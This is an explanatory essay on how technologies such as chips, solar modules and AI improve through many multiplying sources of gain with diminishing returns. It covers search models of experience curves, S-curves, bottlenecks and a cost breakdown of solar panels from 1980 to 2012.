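# How Technologies Improve by Orders of Magnitude: Many Sources of Gain, Each with Diminishing Returns, and the Case of AI

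## The claim and the terms it needs

Some technologies improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Computer chips are the best-known case. In 1960 a single transistor, one of the tiny switches that make up a chip, cost one US dollar. Kressel notes in *The end of Moore's Law?* that a chip with a billion transistors now costs less than three dollars, so the price per transistor has fallen by a factor of more than 300 million. Solar panels and batteries have also become far cheaper, and artificial intelligence (AI) has improved rapidly by some measures.

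A common explanation is that no single invention did it. Engineers found many separate improvements, the gains multiplied together, and new improvements took over as old ones faded. That explanation bundles four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Very large gains are products of several smaller gains from different sources. A source of improvement is one distinct change or input, such as thinner silicon wafers or better training data.
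2. Each source has diminishing returns, meaning that every further unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the one before, or a ceiling beyond which it can give nothing more.
3. The overall trend lasts only while people add new sources or put in growing effort.
4. The sources affect one another. One may strengthen another, overlap with it or hold it back.

Kressel writes that shrinking the transistor drove progress in chips for about five decades, but that its parts now approach atomic dimensions and, at the smallest sizes, the cost of each transistor has started to rise. Designers have turned to stacking circuits in three dimensions and packing memory and logic closer together. Kressel expects these newer methods to keep computers improving, but concedes that there is no reliable general measure of progress in computing systems. Without one, it is hard to say whether the newer methods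 fully replace the gains from shrinking.

### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Diminishing returns do not always imply a ceiling. If a technology starts at a level of 1 and successive improvements add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, its level approaches 2 but never passes it. Toby Walsh used this case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue that a machine could improve itself an infinite number of times without ever more than doubling its intelligence. If the improvements instead add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, each is still smaller than the last, but the total grows without limit, as Roman Yampolskiy pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

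A sum that grows without limit can still grow very slowly. Yampolskiy's sum passes 5 after 83 terms and 10 only after 12,367. Reaching each further whole number takes about 2.7 times as many terms in total as reaching the one before. So if cumulative effort grows 2.7-fold every year, the sum rises by a steady one unit a year, and an observer who looked only at the output would see no sign of diminishing returns. No amount of extra effort can keep Walsh's sum rising at a steady rate, because that sum has a ceiling.

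Some ceilings are obvious. If 80% of a factory's products work, raising that yield can increase its output of working products by at most a factor of 1.25. Other ceilings are in unknown places. Developers score a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and that nobody knows where the floor is. He also expects small reductions near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, in which case the floor on loss would not be a limit on intelligence.

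The distance to a technology's physical limits is a poor guide to how fast it will improve. In a rough note called *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research group Forethought estimated that AI software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology by 6, and chip production using energy captured on Earth by 5. Because these gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add up to 23. The software figure is the midpoint of a guess that runs from 9 to 15, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit.

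### Three ways gains combine

Gains multiply when each one applies to everything that remains after the others. If a solar cell needs half as much silicon, and the price of silicon also halves, the silicon in the cell costs a quarter of what it did. Ten independent twofold gains of this kind multiply to a factor of 1,024.

Improvements combine differently when costs add up. Suppose a product has two parts that cost the same, and one becomes a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other part costs the same as before, and making the first part even cheaper would save almost nothing. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney and colleagues model a technology as a set of components whose costs add up and which constrain one another. In their model, more interlinked designs improve more slowly.

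In the extreme case, the slowest part alone sets the pace. If one station on an assembly line handles ten items an hour and the rest handle a hundred, speeding up the faster stations doesn't increase the line's output. A part that limits the whole in this way is called a bottleneck.

The table compares the three rules for a technology with two sources of improvement, which start out equal.

| How the gains combine | One source improves 100×, the other not at all | Both improve 10× |
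|---|---|---|
| Product | 100× | 100× |
| Sum of two equal costs | about 2× | 10× |
| Weakest link | 1× | 10× |

Under a product it makes no difference where the improvement comes from. Under the other two rules, balance matters a great deal.

Many real cases fall between these rules, and economists have a formula that covers the range. For two inputs L and K, measured relative to today and given equal weight, output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, the formula is close to a weighted product. At −1 it is the sum-of-costs rule, and at very large negative values it is effectively the weakest-link rule. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the formula to AI research, with L as research labour and K as computing power. If K is fixed, L is unlimited and ρ is −0.4, software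 progress could go at most about 6 times faster than today. But economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the cap anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's speed, so knowing that a bottleneck exists is not enough to know how much it limits progress.

### Compute, algorithms and data

According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent AI progress to three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is arithmetic, and training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Algorithms are the methods, such as the network's design and the procedure that adjusts it. Data is the text and other material the model learns from.

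These inputs partly overlap. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The compute figure therefore already reflects the quantity of data, but not its quality, since a token of clean text takes as many operations to read as a token of junk.

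Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to put a better algorithm or better data on the same scale as more compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained with compute C, add the innovation, and measure performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that the model would have needed to do equally well without the innovation. The gain is C′/C, so if the model would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

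Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, is a real example. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, so Davidson and colleagues put its gain on those tests above 20. The gain depends heavily on the test. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow people's instructions, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tasks.

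*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses "software progress" to mean the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether the fall comes from algorithms or data. "Effective compute" is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 80. Effective compute therefore grew about 800,000-fold.

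A source's log share of that growth is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The base-ten logarithms are 4 for compute and 1.9 for algorithms, out of 5.9, so compute has a log share of 68% and algorithms 32%. Crediting each source with the gain that would be lost without it produces shares that add up to far more than 100%. Without algorithms the gain would have been 10,000 instead of 800,000, which gives them 99% of the credit, and the same reasoning gives compute more than 99%.

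The choice of scale can change how large a difference looks. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), measured a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data between 2019 and 2025 and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs. They describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain and model designs for 34%, a ratio of about two to one.

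Log shares add up to 100% only if the gains multiply, and often they overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of improvements to language models one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. Sources can also amplify one another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. Whether to credit the extra gain to the algorithm or to the compute is partly a matter of convention.

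### Two opposite forecasts

People who accept that every source of gain has diminishing returns still draw opposite conclusions about AI. One camp expects smooth, continued progress. Its supporters argue that progress needs no grand breakthrough, only a large stock of possible improvements that accumulate, even if each is small once the easy ones are gone. They cite the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which entrants have cut the time needed to train a small language model many times over through dozens of separate changes. Frontier companies have more options than the contestants because they can also change the data and the hardware.

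Hartmann's *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Hartmann argues that compute, algorithms, data, scientific discovery and the predictability of the world will each run out, and that any one of these constraints is enough to end exponential growth. In sorting algorithms, for example, the big gain came between 1956 and 1959, and everything since has been refinement. Hartmann conceded in replies to readers that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the five. The human brain learns on about 12 watts, so large efficiency gains must exist somewhere.

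Whether the exhaustion of one source is enough to stop progress depends on how the gains combine. Suppose they multiply, and three sources each double performance every year, for a combined factor of eight. If one source stops, performance still grows fourfold a year, which is slower but still exponential. One exhausted source stops overall progress only if the gains combine by something close to the weakest-link rule. Hartmann argues that data is a weakest link of this kind, because extra compute is of little use without more data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers that objection and concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it.

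Both camps still have support. Stanford's AI100 study found that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's own figures are, for now, evidence against this. As Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Then in 2026 loss began to fall steeply again. It looks as if one source of gain took over from another and the older one then revived, although the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact.

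Someone can believe in diminishing returns and still expect fast progress. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

Smooth progress so far doesn't show which forecast is right, because both predict it. Experiments that hold one input fixed while others grow would be better evidence. If gains continue at close to their old rate, the inputs' effects multiply, and if gains fade, there is a bottleneck. It would also help to know how much effort each further doubling takes, because a trend that stays steady only through multiplying spending and staff will slow when that growth stops.

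Breakdowns of past gains are evidence about the size of the stock. They would support the hopeful forecast if different sources led in different periods and many had similar shares of the gain on a log scale. For AI between 2012 and 2023, Gundlach and colleagues instead found that two changes account for most of the efficiency gain. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that one change of network design accounts for 72% of it on a log scale, and that adding a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data brings the total to 88%. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so a halt in compute growth could also slow progress in algorithms. AI companies hold much of the evidence that could test these findings at full scale. Davidson guesses that the companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he has urged them to publish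 the data.

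## Search models of steady improvement

For many products, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage, typically about 20%. Theodore Wright described this pattern, called an experience curve, for aircraft factories in 1936. Cost is proportional to y^(−α), where y is cumulative production and α (alpha) determines how fast cost falls. Returns diminish because the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much production as the first but brings the same percentage saving.

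One family of explanations treats invention as a search. People try new methods more or less at random and keep those that work better.

### One component

The operations researcher John Muth proposed such an explanation in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), deriving the experience curve from random search within a fixed population of possibilities. In the simplest version, a product has one component, whose cost c starts at 1. An engineer repeatedly tries new methods, each equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1, and keeps a new method only if it is cheaper than the current one.

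The chance of success is then equal to c. At a cost of 0.5, half of all new methods are cheaper, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred is. A successful method is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and c, so on average it costs c/2 and saves c/2. Multiplying the chance of success by the average saving gives the expected change per attempt, with t counting the attempts:

dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

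The solution is c = 2/(t + 2), so after many attempts cost falls in proportion to 1/t. This approximation gets the 1/t decline right but overstates the cost by up to a factor of two, because it ignores random variation around the average. The exact average is 1/(1 + t), so it takes 9 attempts to cut the average cost to a tenth of its starting value, 99 to cut it to a hundredth and 999 to cut it to a thousandth.

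Successes get rarer, but each one still halves the cost on average. The expected number of successes in t attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t, the slowly growing sum from Yampolskiy's argument. A thousand attempts bring seven or eight successes, and a million bring about fourteen.

Cost can fall forever in this version only because there is always a method with a cost closer to zero. Muth's fixed population of methods eventually runs out of cheaper ones, and cost stops falling. If the cheapest possible method cost 0.05, for example, the curve would flatten at that cost.

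Good methods may also be scarcer than an even spread between 0 and 1 implies. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney and colleagues represent this scarcity by an exponent γ (gamma). When c is small, the chance that a random method costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, with γ = 1 for the even spread. If γ = 2, halving the current cost cuts the chance that a random method beats it to a quarter, so each halving takes four times as many attempts as the last.

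### Many linked components

McNerney and colleagues apply the same search to a technology with n components, which can be parts or production steps, whose costs add up. A change to one component also affects d − 1 others. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt might force a factory to change its packaging and floor plan. At each attempt, engineers pick a component at random and draw new costs for it and the components that depend on it. They keep all the changes if the combined cost of these components falls, and reject them all otherwise.

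Larger clusters are harder to improve, for a geometric reason. Suppose that d = 2 and γ = 1. The two new costs are then a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and the attempt succeeds if they add up to less than the cluster's current cost, C. For small C, the points that qualify form a triangle in one corner of the square, with area C²/2. With three components they form a pyramid with volume C³/6. In general, the chance of success shrinks in proportion to c^d, or to c^(γd) once the scarcity of good methods comes in. A success still saves an amount proportional to c, so

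dc/dt = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. In the long run cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), which means that the experience curve's exponent α is 1/(γd).

| γd | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Growth in total attempts for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10× |
| 2 | 29% | 100× |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000× |
| 4 | 16% | 10,000× |
| 6 | 11% | 1,000,000× |

A value of 3 gives a fall of 20.6% per doubling, very close to the familiar 20%.

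The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent, so it does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand parts improves more slowly at first than one with ten, because each attempt reaches only a few of the parts. If the thousand parts are independent, the machine needs about a thousand times as many attempts as a single part to reach the same relative cost, but from then on every doubling of attempts brings the same percentage saving as it would for the single part. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with 10 and 30 components and found the slope they had derived. Links between components do slow the long-run rate. With γ = 1, increasing d from 1 to 4 reduces the saving per doubling from 50% to 16%.

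Engineers can therefore speed up later improvement by designing components that affect one another less, but physics limits how independent the components can be. The engineer Daniel Whitney has argued that chips are easier to split into independent parts than engines or motors are. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate one part electrically from the next. Machines that carry a lot of power need closely matched parts, and they produce side effects, such as waste heat, that other parts have to withstand.

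Some evidence suggests that links between parts do slow progress. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) compared 27 kinds of technology whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They took the 100 most-cited patents for each and counted six words that often indicate problems between parts, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which corresponds to about 31% of the variation in rates. Aircraft and power transmission had some of the highest counts, and CT and MRI scanners some of the lowest. The measure is crude, because a patent that described the faults of earlier designs at length would score high even if its parts barely affected one another. Basnet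 and Magee also had to leave out genome sequencing because chemical formulas in the patents distorted the count.

### Bottlenecks and jumps

In real designs, some components have many more links than others. A component can improve through any cluster that contains it, and it usually has the best chance of improving through the smallest one. The technology's long-run rate of improvement depends on the component whose smallest cluster is the largest. Because the total cost is the sum of the component costs, that component makes up a growing share of the total as the others get cheaper, and it becomes a bottleneck.

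McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design. In one, four components tied as the slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. Cost fell fairly smoothly because a lucky break or a long wait in one of the four made only a modest difference to the total. In another, a single component had a smallest cluster of four, and no other component's was larger than two. This design's long-run saving per doubling was 16%, compared with 29% for the first, and its cost fell in steps. Cost barely changed for long periods because attempts to improve the slowest component nearly always failed. When one succeeded, the total cost could drop sharply, and the next-slowest component then limited improvement for a while. These large drops became rarer over time.

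The same search can produce smooth progress or long waits, depending on how a technology's components are linked, so a long period without improvement is weak evidence that the technology has reached its limit. Smooth progress is consistent with a technology whose cost is spread over several components that are about equally hard to improve.

### From effort to time

The models so far measure progress against the number of attempts, but the best-known trends, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), are steady in time. Sahal connected the two in 1979. If cost follows a power law in cumulative effort E, so that it is proportional to E^(−α), and effort grows exponentially at a rate g per year, then cost falls exponentially at a rate of α × g per year.

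Suppose γd = 3, so α is 1/3, and effort is measured by cumulative production, which doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 21% every three years, or 7.4% a year. After 30 years, cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold and the product is about ten times cheaper. Cost plotted against time on a logarithmic scale follows a straight line, even though each 21% fall takes as much production as all that came before it.

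If annual production then levels off, the next three 21% falls take about 5, 10 and 19 years. Progress slows even though the supply of possible improvements is no worse than before.

Production has tended to grow as Sahal's argument requires. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production for almost all of 62 technologies. That makes it hard to tell whether effort or the passage of time lowers costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that the two explanations are indistinguishable if production grows at a constant rate. They also warn that causation can run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

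The same argument applies with researchers in place of production. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* uses a search model to explain why the number of researchers in US manufacturing rose for decades but productivity growth did not. If each further gain takes more searching, a growing number of researchers may be just enough to keep productivity growth steady.

### Overlapping S-curves

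In a rival model, progress comes from a succession of technologies rather than from a single pool of possibilities that slowly gets harder to search. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one levels off. The management writer Richard Foster popularised the theory in 1986. As *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises it, progress is slow at first because engineers have not mastered the technology, speeds up as researchers and money arrive, and slows again because the technology reaches a limit or firms move to an alternative. If each new curve levels off ten times higher than the last, and each starts to rise as its predecessor flattens, overall progress is roughly exponential.

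In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted curves of this kind to the number of transistors per square millimetre in leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They tentatively linked some of the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s.

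The six-wave fit beat a fit with two exponential phases, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. But six S-curves have 18 adjustable numbers, and there were at most 55 yearly data points. The procedure that identified the waves also searched for flat stretches and favored them. The fit is stronger evidence that chip progress was uneven than that it came in exactly six waves.

A more basic objection is that the S-curve picture does not predict how long the flat stretches last or explain why a new curve should arrive just when the old one fades. The midpoints of Burg and Ausubel's waves are between 6 and 11 years apart, but a gap of 30 years would have fitted the theory just as well. Someone who expects an exponential trend to continue because "there will be another S-curve" is assuming that the next curve will arrive in time to sustain the trend.

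Sometimes no new S-curve follows the last one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. The essay also collects cases where people wrongly expected growth to level off. For example, official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it kept growing. We can't predict when an S-curve will level off just from knowing that it eventually will.

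There are two partial answers to the timing objection. First, if a technology draws on a hundred small S-curves at different stages instead of one large one, a delay in one of them slows progress by around 1% instead of halting it. Second, firms can influence the timing. Gordon Moore suggested that Moore's law itself had led chip firms to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. A firm that expects its rivals to stay on the trend has a reason to start work on the next method before the current one stops yielding gains. Neither answer guarantees a successor, and the second depends on having customers who will pay for more performance, which the market for faster aircraft lacked.

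Sood and colleagues tried to estimate the waits from data. They modelled each of 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer memory, as a series of sudden steps separated by flat periods. This model predicted performance better than smooth exponentials and S-curves did. When more technologies competed in a market, the steps were smaller and the waits longer. But some of the flat periods reflect release schedules, because Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, not what laboratories could already do.

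### Ideas recombined across fields

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) proposed an explanation of where new curves come from. Applied research searches a given range of possibilities, while basic research shifts the range. If both continue at a constant level, basic research determines how fast technology improves in the long run, and applied research determines how far practice lags behind knowledge.

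Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add a mechanism in which inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones from a pool that all fields share. For example, light that hits the inside surface of a glass fibre at a shallow angle reflects back in, and engineers have used this effect in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprinting.

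In Basnet and Magee's simulation, ideas are paired at each step, and each pair produces a new idea with probability 0.25. A pool of N ideas forms N/2 pairs, so it grows by an average of 12.5% a step without end. Basnet and Magee considered this unrealistic because it counts endless reuse of the same few ideas as invention, so they did not allow any idea to contain the same basic idea twice. With b basic ideas, there can then be at most 2^b − 1 ideas in total, which is 31 for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and just over a million for twenty. Growth slows as the pool approaches this limit, so the number of ideas follows an S-curve.

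Science can raise the ceiling by supplying new basic ideas, and technology in turn gives science better instruments. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. A pool that grows by 12.5% a step doubles in about six steps, so it can keep growing at that rate in the long run only if a new basic idea arrives at least every six steps or so.

In the short run, the timing matters much less if the stock of unused combinations is large. Simulations that started with twenty basic ideas grew smoothly at the full rate even when science was slow. With five basic ideas and slow science, growth came in bursts and averaged only about 4% a step. A run with ten basic ideas and slow science grew smoothly for a long time, used up its combinations, and then stalled repeatedly until new ones became available. Until the first stall, its growth looked like that of a run with plenty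 of combinations left.

The model also depends on growing effort. Every idea in the pool takes part in an attempt at every step, so the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool. If inventors could make only five attempts a step, they would add 1.25 ideas a step on average, and growth would be linear instead of exponential. Basnet and Magee state this assumption and note that patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates have all grown roughly exponentially. Their exponential trend therefore depends on the same condition as Sahal's.

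To explain why some technologies improve faster than others, they multiply the growth rate of the shared pool by A/d. Here d measures links between components, as in the model of McNerney and colleagues, and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. A is 3 for chips, so making a chip's features 10% smaller in every direction can raise its computing power per unit of volume by about 37%. A is 1 for blast furnaces, so making one 10% larger improves its capacity per dollar by only about 10%. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, whose A is at most about 1. If A for chips is 3, the difference in A accounts for a factor of three, and weaker links between components would have to account for most of the rest.

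### Assumptions that the models cannot test

The match between γd = 3 and the typical experience curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has a good independent measure of γ, so a 20% fall per doubling fits equally well with three linked components and fairly common good methods (d = 3, γ = 1) or with independent components and very scarce good methods (d = 1, γ = 3). McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing many technologies in the hope that differences in γ average out, which is roughly what the patent study did. They also suggest checking whether a technology's experience curve changes slope when engineers redesign it and change the links between its parts.

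These models produce diminishing returns because they assume that engineers always draw from the same range of methods, however good their current method is. If engineers instead learned from each success, a new method might be equally likely to cost anything between zero and twice the current cost. Half of all attempts would then succeed at every stage, and cost would fall exponentially with effort, without diminishing returns. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real designers use what they know and that a model reflecting this could behave differently. Only data on actual effort can show which rule better fits a given technology.

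The search models show that a steady exponential trend can arise without a well-timed series of breakthroughs. If effort stops growing while a large pool of possibilities remains, progress slows gradually, as in the example where successive 21% falls took 5, 10 and 19 years. If a technology instead depends on one S-curve at a time, progress can stop within a few years even while spending still rises, and extra effort on the old method won't restart it.

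## Engineering breakdowns of solar panels and batteries

Search models explain how steady improvement can come from many small gains. To find out which gains mattered for a real product, researchers write its cost as an equation and fill in historical values. Solar panels suit this method because they have a long commercial history. A panel, or module, is a set of connected cells, each made from a thin slice of silicon called a wafer. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that the cost of making a module fell 27-fold, from $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

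### The cost equation

Kavlak and colleagues divide the cost of a module into three parts: silicon; other materials, such as glass, frames and metal pastes; and costs that depend on the size of the manufacturing plant, such as labour, electricity and equipment. The cost per watt is

C = α/(σAηy) × [Avρpₛ + cA + p₀(K/K₀)^(−b)]

The three terms in square brackets are the three parts of the cost per wafer. In the silicon term, A is the wafer's area, ρ is the density of silicon and pₛ is its price. Silicon usage, v, is the wafer's thickness divided by the fraction of purchased silicon that ends up in wafers, since much of it becomes sawdust and scrap. In the next term, c is the cost of other materials per unit of wafer area. In the last term, K is the number of modules the plant makes in a year, and p₀ is the cost per wafer of labour, electricity and equipment at a plant of reference size K₀.

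The fraction in front of the brackets converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. σ is the strength of sunlight (0.1 watts per square centimetre), η is the module's efficiency in turning sunlight into electricity, α is the share of the module's area that the cells cover, and y is the yield, the share of products that work.

The plant-size term has diminishing returns built in. Kavlak and colleagues set b at 0.27, so doubling a plant's output cuts these costs by 17% per wafer. Between 1980 and 2012 a typical plant's output grew 195-fold, from about 17,000 modules a year to 3.35 million, but this cut these costs by only a factor of about four.

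The equation mixes two of the rules for combining gains. Gains multiply within each part, but the costs of the three parts add up. Higher efficiency and yield lower the cost of all three parts.

### Silicon and the slower parts

Four variables changed the cost of silicon per watt between 1980 and 2012:

- The price of silicon fell from $126 to $26 per kilogram, a 4.8-fold gain.
- Silicon usage fell from 0.25 to 0.04 cm, a 6.3-fold gain.
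- Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, a 1.9-fold gain.
- Yield rose from 75% to 95%, a 1.27-fold gain.

None of these gains reached an order of magnitude, but together they multiply to about 73-fold (4.8 × 6.3 × 1.9 × 1.27). The silicon in a watt of capacity cost $10.88 in 1980 and about 14 cents in 2012. On a log scale, silicon usage accounts for 43% of the combined gain, price for 37%, efficiency for 15% and yield for the rest. The gain in silicon usage is the product of two smaller gains. Manufacturers cut wafers from 500 to 180 micrometres thick, a 2.8-fold gain, and raised the fraction of silicon that ended up in wafers from 20% to 45%, a 2.25-fold gain.

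The whole module became only 27 times cheaper because the other two parts improved more slowly.

| Part | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $10.88 (37%) | $0.56 (14%) | $0.14 (14%) | more than 70× |
| Other materials | $9.17 (32%) | $1.19 (29%) | $0.56 (51%) | 16× |
| Plant-size-dependent costs | $9.01 (31%) | $2.33 (57%) | $0.38 (35%) | 24× |
| Whole module | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 | 27× |

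If silicon had been free in 2012, a module would still have cost 94 cents per watt. The cost would have fallen by a factor of 31 since 1980, instead of 27. A 25% drop in the price of silicon would have cut the cost of a module by 9% in 1980 but only 3% in 2012.

As in the search models, the slowest-improving part became the bottleneck, and which part that was changed over time. By 2001, costs that depend on plant size made up 57% of the total. Over the next 11 years they fell sixfold while the cost of other materials only halved, so other materials became the largest part. The 2001 figures are less certain than they look, because the split between materials and other costs comes from a single source describing 1997.

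Beyond the module, design and installation are another bottleneck in lowering the cost of solar systems. The total cost of installing a system has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. Magdalena Klemun and colleagues found that better permitting, system design and other deployment practices contributed only 10% to 15% of that decline. Design and installation now typically make up 35% to 64% of the total cost. Better hardware can also lower these costs indirectly. Module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut total system costs by 17%. About 40% of that saving came from lower design and installation costs, because a given capacity needed fewer panels.

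### Dividing the credit

When several variables change at once, the saving credited to each depends on the order in which an analyst changes them. Suppose a part's cost is quantity times price. The quantity falls from 10 to 5 and the price from 5 to 1, so the cost falls from 50 to 5. If the quantity changes first, it saves 25 and the price then saves 20. If the price changes first, it saves 40 and the quantity then saves only 5. Adding what each change would have saved alone gives 65, which is more than the actual saving of 45.

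Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by imagining that all the variables change together in tiny steps. Their data cover only three years (1980, 2001 and 2012), so they approximate the result. Within each part of the cost, a variable's contribution is

C̃ × ln(the factor by which the variable changed that part's cost)

where C̃ is a kind of average of the part's cost over the period, equal to (start − end)/ln(start/end). In the example, this gives 13.5 to the quantity and 31.5 to the price, which add up to 45. Within a single part, the method therefore divides the money saved by log share.

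For silicon between 1980 and 2001, C̃ is (10.88 − 0.56)/ln(10.88/0.56), or $3.48. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 per kilogram, so the lower price contributed 3.48 × ln(126/36), or about $4.40 per watt. Efficiency affects all three parts and contributed about $6 in total.

The approximation is exact if every variable improved at a constant percentage rate throughout the period. If silicon prices fell mostly in the early 1980s, when modules contained a lot of expensive silicon, the formula understates how much the price decline contributed.

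Data of this kind make it easy to count the same gain twice. Industry sources often report silicon usage in grams per watt. That figure falls when wafers contain less silicon and also when modules become more efficient, because the same silicon then produces more watts. Between 1980 and 2012, silicon usage per module fell 6.3-fold and efficiency rose 1.9-fold, so silicon per watt fell about 12-fold before counting any gain in yield. An analyst who credited the full 12-fold gain to thinner wafers and less waste, and then credited efficiency with another 1.9-fold gain, would count efficiency twice. Kavlak and colleagues therefore measure silicon per module, and plant size in modules per year instead of watts.

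### How the leading source changed

The table lists each variable's share of the money saved. The last column gives approximate log shares for the whole period, calculated by weighting 1980–2001 and 2001–2012 by how much of the 27-fold fall occurred in each, measured on a log scale.

| Source | Change, 1980 to 2012 | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
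| Other materials | about 7× cheaper per unit area | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon usage | 0.25 to 0.04 cm | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Costs at a fixed plant size (p₀) | rose slightly | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

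Efficiency contributed the most in the first period, but its share of the cost reduction then halved, while the share from plant size rose from 8% to 36%. The many-sources explanation predicts this kind of shift from one source to another. No source dominated the whole period, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this even spread may explain why module costs fell fairly steadily.

Measuring each factor's contribution by its share of the dollars saved gives more weight to factors that improved early, when modules were expensive. About 89% of the dollar savings came before 2001, but only 60% of the fall in cost on a log scale did. On a log scale, plant size, efficiency and other materials each account for about 19% of the fall.

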